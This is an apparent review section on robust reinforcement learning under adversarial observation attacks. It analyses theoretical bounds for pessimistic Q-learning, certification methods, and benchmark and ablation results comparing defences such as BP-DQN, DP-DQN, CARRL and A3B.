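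$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\bigl\|Q^*-Q^{\pi_n\circ\omega_n}\bigr\|_\infty\le\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=2\varepsilon\gamma\Bigl(l_r+l_p|S|\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Bigr)$$

On the left is the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the optimal values without an attacker and the values the agent really earns under attack, after many sweeps. |S| is the number of states. The proof has four steps:

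1. **Slope.** No future return exceeds R_max/(1 − γ). Between states a distance *d* apart, a Q-value can therefore change by at most *Ld*, where *L* is the expression in brackets in the formula for Δ.
2. **One decision.** The true state and the worst state the agent considers are at most 2ε apart. In the true state, the maximin action is therefore worth at most 2ε*L* less than the best action.
3. **One sweep.** A pessimistic sweep and an ordinary sweep from the same table differ by at most γ · 2ε*L*, which is Δ.
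4. **Many sweeps.** An ordinary sweep multiplies the distance to Q\* by at most γ, and pessimism adds at most Δ. In the long run, the distance is at most Δ/(1 − γ). Carrying this error through to the policy's real return gives the full bound.

The published proof has a gap in the second step. Sun and Zheng prove the slope limit for the Q-function of a fixed policy under a fixed attack, but then apply it to Q_n, which comes from policies and attacks that change at every sweep. The gap is easy to close because Q_n is still the return over *n* steps, and the slope calculation does not require a fixed policy. Since the table starts at zero, no entry can exceed R_max/(1 − γ), and the same *L* applies.

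The theorem covers the attack ω_n, which uses only the current table. An attacker that plans ahead could do more damage, but the bound still holds for every attacker that stays within the budget, because the second step works for any observation within ε of the true state.

The guarantee does not extend to BP-DQN or DP-DQN. A trained network can have much steeper slopes than the exact Q-function, and can contain the narrow spikes that CAR-DQN is designed to remove.

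The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, *l*_r = 1, *l*_p = 0.01, 100 states and rewards between 0 and 1, *L* = 1 + 0.01 × 100 × 10 = 11 and Δ = 1.98. Multiplying Δ by the factor 1.9/0.01 = 190 gives a bound of about 376. No return can exceed 10 here, so even an agent that earned nothing would satisfy the bound. The budget ε would have to be below about 0.0027 for the bound to exclude anything.

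The bound is even looser in deterministic environments. In a grid, the same action from two neighbouring cells leads to two different cells with certainty, so *l*_p is 1. With 25 cells, the same γ and an attacker who can misreport the position by one cell, the bound exceeds 85,000. In a continuous space, |S| is infinite. Belief inference also doesn't tighten the bound, because the proof always uses the whole ε-ball.

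### The greedy rule has an equally good bound

Theorem 1 would favour pessimism only if the greedy rule had a worse bound. Sun and Zheng do not make this comparison, but a short calculation is enough. Suppose Q\* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. The agent observes *s̃* and takes *â*, the best action there. For any other action *a*,

$$Q^*(s,\hat a)\;\ge\;Q^*(\tilde s,\hat a)-\varepsilon L\;\ge\;Q^*(\tilde s,a)-\varepsilon L\;\ge\;Q^*(s,a)-2\varepsilon L$$

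The first and last inequalities use the slope, and the middle one holds because *â* is the best action at *s̃*. The greedy agent therefore loses at most 2ε*L* per decision, the same limit as for the maximin agent.

Over a whole episode the greedy bound is even smaller. Ordinary Q-iteration converges to Q\*, so the table contributes no error and the bound is Δ/(1 − γ). In the worked case that is 19.8, compared with 376 from Theorem 1. Applying the maximin rule to the exact Q\*, the ideal form of CARRL's approach, also gives a bound of 19.8. The extra factor of 19 in Theorem 1 comes from the pessimistic target, which can move the table away from Q\*.

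These bounds don't show that the greedy rule is better, because actual losses can be far below them. In the corridor, the value of stepping falls from 9 in *s*₂ to −10 in *s*₃, so *L* is at least 19 and the bound for both rules is at least 38 per decision. The greedy agent can actually lose 14, and the maximin agent loses at most 4. Pessimism is most useful where a small error about the state makes a good action disastrous. *L* is large there, so a bound based on *L* is too loose to separate the two rules.

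### A guaranteed minimum return

A more useful proof would give a minimum for the return under attack. An idealised form of the deep target does this, although Sun and Zheng do not state the result. For each next state, let the target use the most damaging observation and take the maximin value over the ball around it:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\min_{\tilde s'\in B_\varepsilon(s')}\max_{a'}\min_{\bar s\in B_\varepsilon(\tilde s')}\hat Q(\bar s,a')$$

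This update is a contraction for γ below 1, so repeated updates converge to a single table. The maximin policy for that table earns at least the listed values against any attacker within the budget. Whatever the attacker shows in *s′*, the true state is among the candidates, so the chosen action is worth at least its lowest value over them. The update's target is never higher than that lowest value, and the same argument applies at every later step.

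In the corridor, this gives a minimum of 4 from *s*₁, where the agent would really get 6. The deep target is safe as a guarantee because it underestimates, but it can still lead to a poor choice. If the outside path at the junction were worth 5, the agent would take it, although the corridor would return 6 under attack. The guarantee does not cover the published deep agents, because they rely on a learned network, a few predicted states and an approximate attack.

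### Certificates for one trained policy

One can often learn more by fixing a trained policy and calculating its worst return directly. In a finite environment the answer can be exact. Zhang and colleagues repeat the update

$$V(s)\leftarrow\min_{\tilde s\in B_\varepsilon(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

For a fixed policy, the worst-case Bellman update is a contraction, so repeating it converges to the policy's return under the most damaging possible attack. This evaluation works for a pessimistic agent even if its training never converged. The state has to include any belief set the agent keeps, as in the attacker's MDP.

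Atari games have too many states for this, but verifying every action can serve the same purpose. At a budget of 1/255, Zhang and colleagues verified all of SA-DQN's actions in their test games of Freeway and Pong, so no permitted attack could have changed those scores. They verified 98.4% of actions in BankHeist but only 47.5% in RoadRunner. The scores in those two games are not guaranteed, because a single changed action can alter the rest of a game.

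Another approach adds random noise to the agent's observations. If the noise is Gaussian, a small shift by the attacker changes the probabilities of the noisy observations only slightly, which limits how much the distribution of returns can change. Li and colleagues review several methods based on this "smoothing" in their 2026 certification paper. One of them, CROP (2022), samples many noisy episodes and calculates a statistical lower bound on the return. ReCePS (2024) finds a lower bound by solving a convex optimisation problem.

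Li and colleagues extend ReCePS from the average return to a measure that also penalises risk:

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\bigl[e^{\beta G}\bigr]\;\approx\;\mathbb E[G]+\frac\beta2\,\mathrm{Var}[G]$$

Here *G* is the return. When β is negative, a policy with steady returns scores higher than one with the same average return but more variation. The experiments used OpenAI Gym environments, a standard collection of test tasks, and a problem of deciding when to replace a machine. Policies trained with some risk aversion generally had higher certified minimums than risk-neutral ones, especially at large budgets. With too much risk aversion, the policies became overly conservative and the minimums fell. Risk aversion here concerns chance variation in the return, not uncertainty about the true state.

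The certificates of Li and colleagues use a budget that limits the total shift over an episode instead of the shift at each step. If an attacker shifts all four CartPole readings by 0.01 at each of 200 steps, the total measured by Euclidean distance is 0.01 × √800, or about 0.28. To cover this attack, a certificate needs a budget about 28 times the shift in a single reading. The guarantee also applies only to the policy with the added noise, which may earn less than the original when nobody attacks.

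## Evidence from benchmark comparisons: scores under standard attacks

The guarantees above do not cover the neural-network versions of pessimistic Q-learning, so the evidence for them comes from test scores. Sun and Zheng tested BP-DQN, which predicts the true state from history, in a grid world with continuous coordinates. They tested DP-DQN, which denoises the screen, on the Atari games Pong and Freeway. The baselines were plain DQN and three regularised agents: SA-DQN, WocaR and RADIAL. They attacked every agent with PGD, MinBest and PA-AD and averaged ten games for each score.

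None of the competing defences used adversarial co-training, which Sun and Zheng consider too computationally demanding for games with raw pixels. Nakanishi and colleagues add that co-training is difficult with DQN, because the attacker needs a fixed agent to learn against and DQN updates its policy constantly. DQN also learns from old games in its replay memory, whereas ATLA and its successor PA-ATLA work with learners such as PPO, which learn only from games played by their current policy. Sun and Zheng's scores therefore compare pessimism only with regularisation.

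### The grid world

The agent starts at a random point on a 10-by-10 map with walls and moves 0.5 units at a time in one of eight directions. Each move subtracts 1 point, reaching the gold adds 200, and reaching the bomb subtracts 50. The game lasts at most 100 moves. An agent that reaches neither the gold nor the bomb scores −100, and one that finds the gold in 25 moves scores 175. Most averages between these two values reflect a mix of successes and failures.

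The table gives the average scores with no attack and under attack at the larger of the two budgets, ε = 0.5, which equals the length of one move.

| Agent | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 157 | −53 | 98 | −36 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | −100 | −100 | −68 |
| WocaR | −63 | −63 | −63 | −63 |
| RADIAL | −100 | −96 | −100 | −100 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 114 | 177 |

BP-DQN has the highest score in every column. Sun and Zheng suggest that the regularised agents fail under attack because most altered positions in this environment are themselves valid positions, so the attack changes what the observation means. But these agents also did far worse than plain DQN when there was no attack. For SA-DQN and WocaR, Sun and Zheng offer two possible reasons: the agents trained on true states but had to act on altered observations, and interval bound propagation gave loose bounds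 on the Q-values.

The first reason cannot explain the scores without an attack, because the agents then see true states in deployment too. Loose bounds could explain them, since they make the penalty stricter than necessary. But the strength of the penalty is adjustable, and SA-DQN with a penalty of zero is DQN, so a well-tuned SA-DQN should score close to 157 without an attack. Sun and Zheng trained SA-DQN and WocaR with the default settings from the original papers, whose experiments with the DQN versions used Atari games. The score of 21 suggests that these settings were badly wrong for a small grid world.

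Plain DQN is the more informative comparison here. BP-DQN outscores it by more than 200 points under PGD and PA-AD, far more than chance would explain. Under MinBest the gap is only 16 points, with a standard error of about 56, so it could easily be due to chance. The scores are consistent with about eight successes in ten games for BP-DQN and seven for DQN. BP-DQN also had more training, because it started from a DQN already trained for a million frames and continued for another million.

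Some of the numbers are odd. WocaR has the same average and spread under all three attacks at ε = 0.5, as one would expect from an agent whose moves do not depend on its observations. DQN's average and spread under MinBest are identical at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. A fivefold increase in the budget should have changed the scores, so one of these entries may be a copying error.

### Pong and Freeway

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. The table shows scores without an attack and under PA-AD. DP-DQN-O is the slower version, and DP-DQN-F is the faster, distilled one.

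| Agent | Pong, no attack | Pong, 3/255 | Pong, 15/255 | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, 3/255 | Freeway, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 | −19 | −21 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | 18.7 | −20 | 30 | 9.5 | 0 |
| WocaR | 21 | 19.7 | −21 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| RADIAL | 21 | 21 | −19 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 21.6 |
| DP-DQN-O | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 28.8 | 28.3 | 28.8 |
| DP-DQN-F | 20.8 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 28.9 |

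Under both PGD and MinBest attacks at 15/255, the regularised agents lose almost every point in Pong, while both versions of DP-DQN score close to what they do without an attack. DP-DQN's advantage in Freeway is smaller than it looks, because an agent that always moves forward, whatever it sees, scores about 21. Sun and Zheng found that WocaR had learned to do this at the largest attack budget, and RADIAL has the same score. DP-DQN scores about 7 points more than this strategy.

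RADIAL is the best agent in both games at smaller budgets. Sun and Zheng write that DP-DQN outperforms all other baselines under strong attacks such as PA-AD, but their main table omits RADIAL. In the fuller appendix table, RADIAL beats both versions of DP-DQN under PA-AD at 1/255 and 3/255. Without an attack, DP-DQN-O scores about one point lower than plain DQN in Pong and about five points lower in Freeway. The gap for DP-DQN-F is much smaller in Pong and about three points in Freeway, although its test settings varied with the attack and the budget.

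The comparison also understates what SA-DQN can do. Zhang and colleagues verified that no permitted attack at 1/255 could have lowered their own SA-DQN agent's scores in their Freeway test games. The SA-DQN agent in Sun and Zheng's table falls from 30 to 20.1 on Freeway under PA-AD at the same budget, so it must have been less robust than Zhang and colleagues' agent.

The attackers may have been weak as well. Against plain DQN in Pong, PA-AD at 1/255 left a score of −18.2, while the simpler PGD attack reached −21. In the paper that introduced PA-AD, it brought a DQN agent down to −21 with about a twentieth of that budget. In the grid world, MinBest, which ignores the future, hurt BP-DQN more than PA-AD did, although a well-trained attacker that plans ahead should do at least as much damage. These results weaken the evidence from DP-DQN's high scores under PA-AD.

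### Training without a clean environment

All of these agents learned from true, unaltered states during training. Sun and Zheng also ran a preliminary trial in which the agent had clean states only for its first 30 games, enough to train its belief model or diffusion model. It then trained its Q-function under a PGD attack, with a budget of 0.1 in the grid world and 1/255 in Freeway. In place of the true state, the grid-world agent stored the average of its predicted states, and the Freeway agent stored denoised versions of the altered screens.

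| Test | Clean training | Training under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, no attack | 163 | 102 |
| Grid world, PGD, ε = 0.5 | 176 | 56 |
| Grid world, PA-AD, ε = 0.5 | 177 | 13 |
| Freeway, no attack | 31.2 | 29.4 |
| Freeway, PA-AD, ε = 15/255 | 28.9 | 23.6 |

Sun and Zheng call this a small performance loss and say the agents remain highly robust. That is true of most of the Freeway results but not of the grid world. A score of 13, with a standard deviation of 140, would fit an agent that finds the gold in about four games out of ten, whereas the agent with clean training found it nearly every time. The results probably differ because denoising can bring an altered Freeway screen close to the true one, while in the grid world an average of predicted coordinates may be a position where the agent never was, and the Q-function then learns the wrong value for it.

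### CARRL against an undefended agent

Everett and colleagues compared CARRL only with the ordinary DQN it is built on, so their tests show the effect of adding the maximin rule to a given network but not how CARRL compares with other defences.

In the most realistic task in the CARRL experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting a pedestrian. The robot moved at 1 metre per second and chose among 11 changes of heading. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.25 for a collision. The attack altered only the pedestrian's observed position, and each result was an average over 100 trials for each of five random seeds. Collisions became rarer as CARRL's assumed attack budget increased. The reward also rose until the budget reached about 0.1, then dropped sharply above about 0.2. CARRL helped most under the largest attacks.

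The rule also reduced collisions when the observations were accurate but the pedestrian deliberately steered into the robot's path, although it was not designed for this danger. A robot that assumed some error in the pedestrian's position kept a greater distance. The gain in reward was smaller than under altered observations.

CARRL scored best on CartPole and Pong when the budget it assumed was close to the attacker's real one. It may score lower if the person deploying it doesn't know the attacker's budget.

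### CARRL, A3B and PROTECTED in one comparison

Belaire and colleagues tested CARRL alongside several other defences, including their own belief-weighting method, A3B. Each score averages the results of five separately trained agents over 50 games each, so a single lucky or unlucky training run has less influence than in Sun and Zheng's tests.

The tasks came from Atari, from the MuJoCo simulator of walking robots, and from Highway, a set of simple driving simulations. The attacks included PGD with a stated budget of 0.1 and MAD (maximal action difference) with a budget of 0.15. MAD looks for the observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities.

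| Task | CARRL, no attack | CARRL, PGD | A3B, no attack | A3B, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 13 | 6 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 18.5 | 15.4 | 33.2 | 31.1 |
| RoadRunner | 26,510 | 22,100 | 44,290 | 42,645 |
| Highway driving | 24.4 | 12.4 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| Merging into traffic | 12.6 | 12.0 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

On the Atari games, CARRL loses much of the clean return, which fits Belaire and colleagues' argument that maximising the worst case is too cautious when nobody attacks. On the highway task, by contrast, CARRL does well without an attack but loses half its score under PGD and four fifths under MAD, so caution about the current observation did not keep the car safe.

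CARRL's score of 13 in Pong is weak evidence about pessimism in general. In the CARRL paper's own Pong test, the agent considered only a few possible heights of the ball. If it must allow for a change of 0.1 in every pixel, its bounds on the Q-values become so loose that its ranking of the actions may be almost arbitrary. DP-DQN-O also uses the maximin rule, on four denoised images, and scores 19.9 in unattacked Pong. Belaire and colleagues did not test BP-DQN or DP-DQN, so their results do not show whether A3B is better than a pessimistic agent with a narrower set of possible states.

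On the simulated robots, each finished agent faced a new PA-AD attacker trained against it for 500 episodes. The comparison includes PROTECTED both with and without its adaptation between episodes.

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | −388 | 427 | 167 | −121 |
| RADIAL | 3,441 | 3,703 | 2,288 | 2,567 |
| WocaR | 4,148 | 3,895 | 2,387 | 2,779 |
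| PROTECTED, adapting | 4,411 | 5,803 | 2,896 | 4,312 |
| PROTECTED, not adapting | 2,331 | 4,480 | 2,210 | 3,103 |
| A3B | 4,478 | 4,931 | 2,580 | 3,205 |

A3B beats both regularised agents on all four robots. PROTECTED with adaptation leads on Walker2d, Hopper and Ant, and is practically level with A3B on HalfCheetah. Belaire and colleagues exclude the adapting version when they mark the best scores, because the other agents cannot learn from failed episodes. Where such learning is acceptable, PROTECTED is the stronger defence in this table. PROTECTED also faced a different attacker from the other agents, because each of its policies has its own PA-AD attacker and the test sampled from these attackers.

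A3B's clean return is close to that of undefended PPO on HalfCheetah and Ant, higher on Walker2d, and about 9% lower on Hopper. If these results hold up, an agent can take hidden true states into account without losing much return when it is not under attack.

### Why scores from different papers do not fit together

RADIAL's results in Pong show the risk of combining these tables. In Sun and Zheng's test, RADIAL scores −21 under PGD with a budget of 15/255, or about 0.06. In Belaire and colleagues' test, it scores a perfect 21 under PGD with a stated budget of 0.1. Both papers used ten PGD steps. A larger budget cannot make the best possible attack weaker, so the two tests must differ in some other way, perhaps in how they scale the pixels or in the attack's objective.

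Some scores in these tables may not come from new experiments. Belaire and colleagues say they copied CAR-DQN's scores from the CAR-DQN paper, where the PGD budget was only 0.02. CAR-DQN's 33.7 in Freeway therefore does not show that it is more robust than A3B, which scored 31.1 at a budget of 0.1. Belaire and colleagues also report WocaR scores in Freeway of 31.2 without an attack and 19.8 under MAD at a budget of 0.15. Sun and Zheng report the same two averages, with nearly the same spreads, but they list the second under MinBest at 3/255. At least one of the papers may have reused an older result under the wrong label.

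Later work has repeated only part of the original comparison. In 2025, Sun and colleagues, whose group includes one of DP-DQN's designers, retested DP-DQN in Freeway. It scored between 29.0 and 30.8 under PGD, MinBest and PA-AD at budgets of 1/255 and 15/255, close to the 2024 results. The attacks changed the agent's action on only 3% to 10% of steps, which is direct evidence that denoising removes most of their effect. The same paper tests the defences in AirSim, a more realistic driving simulator, but with a new attack that does not stay within an ε-ball. Venkatesh and colleagues built their own grid worlds in 2026 but ran neither BP-DQN nor the regularised agents, so BP-DQN's large lead in the grid world still lacks an independent check.

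A stricter comparison judges each agent by its worst result across attacks. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* does this for PPO agents on MuJoCo, with six attacks that range from random noise to learned attackers. In Sun and Zheng's results at 15/255, DP-DQN-O's worst scores are 19.3 in Pong and 28.6 in Freeway, while the best regularised results by the same standard are −21 and 21.6. In the grid world at ε = 0.5, BP-DQN's worst score is 114 and plain DQN's is −53. The advantage at large budgets therefore does not depend on choosing a favourable attack from the three.

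An agent's lowest score across several attacks is only an upper limit on what it would earn under the strongest possible attack. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), which trains agents to have high certified returns, found that its agents earned more under actual attacks than their certificates guaranteed. One reason is that a certificate has to cover the worst case. The other is that the attacks in those tests used their budget from the first step onwards instead of saving it for the steps where a mistake would reduce the return most.

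## Evidence from swapping components: where the robustness comes from

A pessimistic agent differs from an ordinary DQN in three ways. It narrows the set of possible true states, chooses actions by the maximin rule, and trains on a pessimistic target. Benchmark scores measure the complete agent, so they don't show which of these provides the robustness. If it comes from the learned Q-function, an operator can train pessimistically and then deploy the greedy rule, which takes less computation. If it comes from the decision rule, the agent has to search over possible states at every step, but the operator may be able to add this search to an existing network without retraining.

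### The 2024 ablation

Sun and Zheng tested agents with only some of the components. They attacked the grid-world agents with PGD at ε = 0.5 and the Pong agents with PA-AD at 15/255, and averaged each score over ten games.

| Agent | Grid world | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | −53 | −21 |
| Maximin only | −71 | −21 |
| Belief (grid world) or denoising (Pong) only | 45.7 | 18.8 |
| Both | 176 | 19.3 |

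In the grid world, neither component alone comes close to the full agent's score, and maximin alone is no better than a plain DQN. In Pong, denoising alone recovers almost all of the lost score. Adding maximin raises the score by half a point, which is less than the standard error of the difference. The gain is probably small because the four denoised images look so alike that the same action is best in all of them.

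These agents also differ in ways their labels don't describe. The "maximin only" agent used the full method's network but drew its possible states at random from the ε-ball. In Pong, these random draws are noisy images, whereas the network learned from denoised ones, so the score of −21 is weak evidence of how pessimism would do over valid screens. The "belief only" agent used an ordinary DQN and acted greedily on a single predicted state. The full agent differs from it in the network, the number of candidate states and the decision rule, so the ablation does not show whether the agent needs pessimism in training, in deployment or in both.

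### PB-GT and the two-by-two test

Venkatesh and colleagues, who include both designers of the original method, addressed this question with a new agent called PB-GT (pessimistic behaviour, greedy target). During training, PB-GT faces an attacker and chooses its actions by the maximin rule over a belief set, as the pessimistic agent does. But it learns from the ordinary greedy target at the true next state, and after training it drops the belief set and acts greedily.

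| | Ordinary Q-learning | Pessimistic Q-learning | PB-GT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in training | Greedy, on true states | Maximin, under attack | Maximin, under attack |
| Training target | Greedy | Pessimistic | Greedy |
| Deployed rule | Greedy | Maximin | Greedy |

The pessimistic agent and PB-GT differ in both their target and their deployed decision rule, so comparing them directly would not separate the two effects. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore tested all four combinations of learned Q-function and decision rule. If two combinations share a Q-function, any difference between their results comes from the rule alone. Differences between the Q-functions under the same rule come mostly from the target, although the two agents also visited different states in training.

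In theory, PB-GT with its own greedy rule should offer little protection. It uses the ordinary Q-learning target, so with γ below 1 and enough exploration it converges to the same Q\* as an agent trained without an attacker. Training under attack changes only how often each state comes up. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021, using a table-based agent, that even exact Q-values do not protect a greedy agent.

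### The tabular grid: 500 seeds

The largest experiment used the five-by-five grid in which the attacker can misreport the agent's position by one cell. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the gold, loses 10 for reaching the bomb, and loses 1 for every other move. An episode can last up to 1,000 moves, so an attacker can do far more damage by trapping the agent in a loop than by leading it to the bomb.

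Venkatesh and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with 500 random seeds. For each seed they trained an ordinary agent for 2,000 episodes, then made two copies and trained one pessimistically and the other as PB-GT for 500 more. They tested every combination against each of 21 learned attackers and with no attack, and recorded the lowest of the 22 average returns.

By this measure, the maximin rule beat the greedy rule on 89.6% of seeds with the pessimistic Q-function and on 76.4% with the PB-GT Q-function. The pessimistic target made less difference, since when both agents used the maximin rule, the one with the pessimistic Q-function did better on 65.4% of seeds. PB-GT with its own greedy rule did about as badly as ordinary Q-learning, so training under attack was not enough to make a greedy agent robust.

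The table below gives average returns, since win rates do not show how large the gains were. It includes the worst result over only the 15 attackers that see the true state but not the agent's belief set.

| Q-function | Deployed rule | No attack | Worst of 15 attackers | Worst of 22 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7.35 | −969 | −969 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7.45 | −950 | −950 |
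| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −976 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Maximin | −732 | −543 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Maximin | −687 | −496 | −744 |

Against the 15 attackers, switching the decision rule from greedy to maximin gains 407 points with the PB-GT Q-function and 480 with the pessimistic one. Training with the pessimistic target gains 47 points under the maximin rule but loses about 25 under the greedy rule. This is strong evidence that the decision rule provides most of the protection.

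The case is weaker under all 22 conditions, where the maximin rule gains only 102 points with the PB-GT Q-function and adding the pessimistic target gains another 104. When each agent faces only the three attackers trained against its own rule, the maximin rule does worse than the greedy rule with the PB-GT Q-function, averaging −611 against −564. The attackers trained against the maximin agents could also see the belief set. The pessimistic Q-function with the maximin rule averages −435 and beats the PB-GT Q-function with the same rule on 79.0% of seeds. The target therefore matters more against the best-informed attackers on this grid than the headline win rates suggest.

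The pessimistic target helps only when the agent also uses the maximin rule once deployed. In the earlier junction example, assigning a lower value to entering the corridor does not help an agent that will not take the detour.

Even the best combination is robust only compared with the others. Its return of −744 in its worst condition means that the agent wanders until time runs out in most episodes.

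### The continuous grid and CartPole

The next test used the continuous grid with ε = 0.25, a neural network instead of a table, and an interval box as the belief set. A barrier forces the agent through a gap, and a second bomb touches the gold. Episodes last at most 100 moves.

Venkatesh and colleagues swapped the decision rules on only five of the ten seeds used in the full comparison, and the table gives averages over those five. The "search" attacker tries 32 altered observations at each step and shows the agent the one that leads its actual rule to the worst action. The "learned" attacker is a DQN trained against that particular agent.

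| Q-function | Deployed rule | No attack | Search | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB-GT | Greedy | 4.6 | −17.0 | −17.6 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | 4.4 | −15.4 | −15.1 |
| PB-GT | Maximin | 4.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Pessimistic | Maximin | 2.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The maximin rule beat the greedy rule on all five seeds, for both Q-functions and against both attackers. The pessimistic target brought no measurable gain. The PB-GT Q-function was slightly better on average than the one trained with the pessimistic target in all three conditions, and it was better on every seed with no attack and against the learned attacker. Five seeds are too few to conclude that the pessimistic target does harm, but these results give no reason to use it in this environment.

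That result may not hold for every pessimistic target. In the corridor example, the target that Venkatesh and colleagues use gave *s*₁ a value of 9. Algorithm 1's target gave it 6, which is the return a maximin agent would get from there under attack. Nobody has yet repeated the swap with Algorithm 1's target.

The most direct test of the decision rule comes from CartPole, in a version with a maximum score of 500. Venkatesh and colleagues took five ordinary DQNs trained without attacks and changed only the rule for choosing actions. The two attacks could shift each of the four readings by up to 0.05. One added random noise, and the other tried 32 random shifts at each step and used the most damaging.

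| Rule on the untouched networks | No attack | Random noise | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 500 | 291 | 300 |
| Maximin over random points in the ε-ball | 500 | 287 | 345 |
| Maximin over the interval box | 500 | 500 | 500 |

With the interval box, all five networks kept a perfect score under both attacks. Their greedy scores under random noise ranged from 116 to 500, and one network needed no defence. Agents with a pessimistically fine-tuned last layer scored slightly lower than the untouched networks with the same kind of box, at 484 under noise and 459 under random search.

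PB-GT did worse than the ordinary DQN on CartPole, with returns of 131 under noise, 134 under random search and 418 with no attack. Part of that gap may be because Venkatesh and colleagues trained PB-GT for a fixed number of steps, whereas for the pessimistic agent they saved the weights every 5,000 steps and kept the version with the best clean return.

Some attacks within the same budget brought the scores below perfect. One added a constant error to the readings for the pole's angle and angular velocity, using whichever of nine such errors did the most damage. Under this attack, the untouched networks averaged 429 with the box and 179 with the greedy rule. When the attacker could pick a new error from the same nine at each step, the scores were 419 and 403, so the box hardly helped. A learned attacker's failure against the box is not evidence of robustness, because that attacker never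 managed to end an episode against the box during its own training.

In the CartPole tests by Everett and colleagues, CARRL restored an ordinary network's return without using any history, whereas the random points in the table above gave little or no benefit. This may be because a few random points can miss the states where an action fails, which CARRL's certified bound cannot do. The comparison is loose, however, because the tests used different networks, attackers and episode lengths.

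### How much history contributes

For the continuous grid, Venkatesh and colleagues also trained a pessimistic agent that had no memory and used the whole ε-ball around each observation. Over ten seeds, it averaged −26.0 against the search attacker, compared with 2.0 for the agent with the interval box and −20.8 for an ordinary DQN. Pessimism without history was therefore no better than no defence, as in the 2024 grid world.

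The 28-point gap comes partly from training, because the memoryless agent also used the ε-ball while it learned, which made its Q-function worse. Under the greedy rule with no attack, its network earned 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the network trained with the box. CartPole gives a cleaner comparison because all three rules there used the same weights, although the box and the random points also differed in how they covered the set.

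Evidence that history helps also comes from outside this line of work. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) calculates near-optimal strategies for the agent and the attacker together, instead of training either. The method converts the problem into a game in which only one side sees the true state, then tightens upper and lower bounds on the game's value until they nearly meet.

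Kaplowitz and colleagues applied it to a version of Freeway that lasts only 12 decisions. From a fixed start, the agent could play optimally without looking at the screen, so no attack on its observations could hurt it. They therefore had the game begin in one of two states, chosen with equal probability, whose screens were similar enough for the attacker to pass one off as the other.

The agent's expected score was 0.857 with no attacker. With an attacker, it fell to about 0.759 when neither side could use the past and to 0.817 when both could, so access to history recovered about three fifths of the loss. This comparison measures the value of memory under near-optimal play, without a learned belief or maximin approximation that could confound the result, but the game was very short.

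Memory can also help the attacker. Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed a small game in which the agent makes one move, chance selects the next state, the attacker reports that state truthfully or falsely, and the agent moves again. Without memory, the attacker must misreport in the same way whatever the agent's opening move was, and the game is worth 0.25 to the agent. When both sides remember the opening move, the attacker can tailor its false reports to that move, and the value falls to 0. The agent does worse here because the attacker gained memory too. Against an attacker that already has memory, remembering more cannot make an optimal agent worse off, since the agent could ignore what it remembers.

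Giving the agent memory also does not remove one of the theoretical limits on these defences. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that in some problems no policy is best from every starting state, even if the agent can use its whole history. Earlier work had shown this only for agents that act on the current observation alone.

### The learned belief that failed

The learned particle belief that Venkatesh and colleagues abandoned on CartPole did not need known dynamics, unlike the interval box. With no attack, the agent using it averaged 132 points, compared with 499 for the ordinary DQN. Against a trained attacker, it scored 11, compared with 113 for the ordinary DQN.

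The score fell for two separate reasons. With the greedy rule and true observations, the fine-tuned network scored 334, so training had already lowered its score by 165 points. Choosing actions by the maximin rule over the learned particles lowered it by another 202. The particles may not have included the true state, but the experiment does not show whether this caused the second drop.

Venkatesh and colleagues did not run BP-DQN itself, so the failure does not show that its belief is unreliable in general. They also tested no Atari games, so their finding about the decision rule applies to small environments where a program can calculate a sound belief set. An operator who has only a learned belief cannot assume that adding the maximin rule to an existing network will help.

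### The price of caution

The maximin rule did the most harm on the tabular grid when there was no attack. The full pessimistic agent averaged −687, while ordinary Q-learning averaged 7.35. In a log of 50 seeds, 69.7% of the pessimistic agent's episodes ran out of time. Each of these episodes scores −1,000, so time-outs account for almost all of the loss.

The learned values were mostly good enough to reach the gold, since the same Q-function had a median return of 7.09 with the greedy rule. The problem came from taking the worst case over the agent's belief set, which held three or four cells on average and rarely shrank to one. With no attacker, nothing in this grid is random, so an agent that returns to the same cell with the same belief set will repeat its moves until the episode ends.

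Attacks often improved the agent's results, because false observations narrowed the belief set. On 268 of the 500 seeds, the worst of the agent's 22 results came from the condition with no attack.

On Atari, the loss for DP-DQN-O was small, about one point in Pong and five in Freeway. Sun and Zheng suggest that no fixed policy can be best against every kind of attack, and that an agent could adapt to the actual attack using data collected after deployment. Venkatesh and colleagues think the tabular loss is much larger because a one-cell error is large on a map five cells wide and often puts the agent next to the bomb. In the 2024 grid world, the error was at most 0.5 on a map 10 units wide. They have not tested this explanation, because doing so would require a larger grid.

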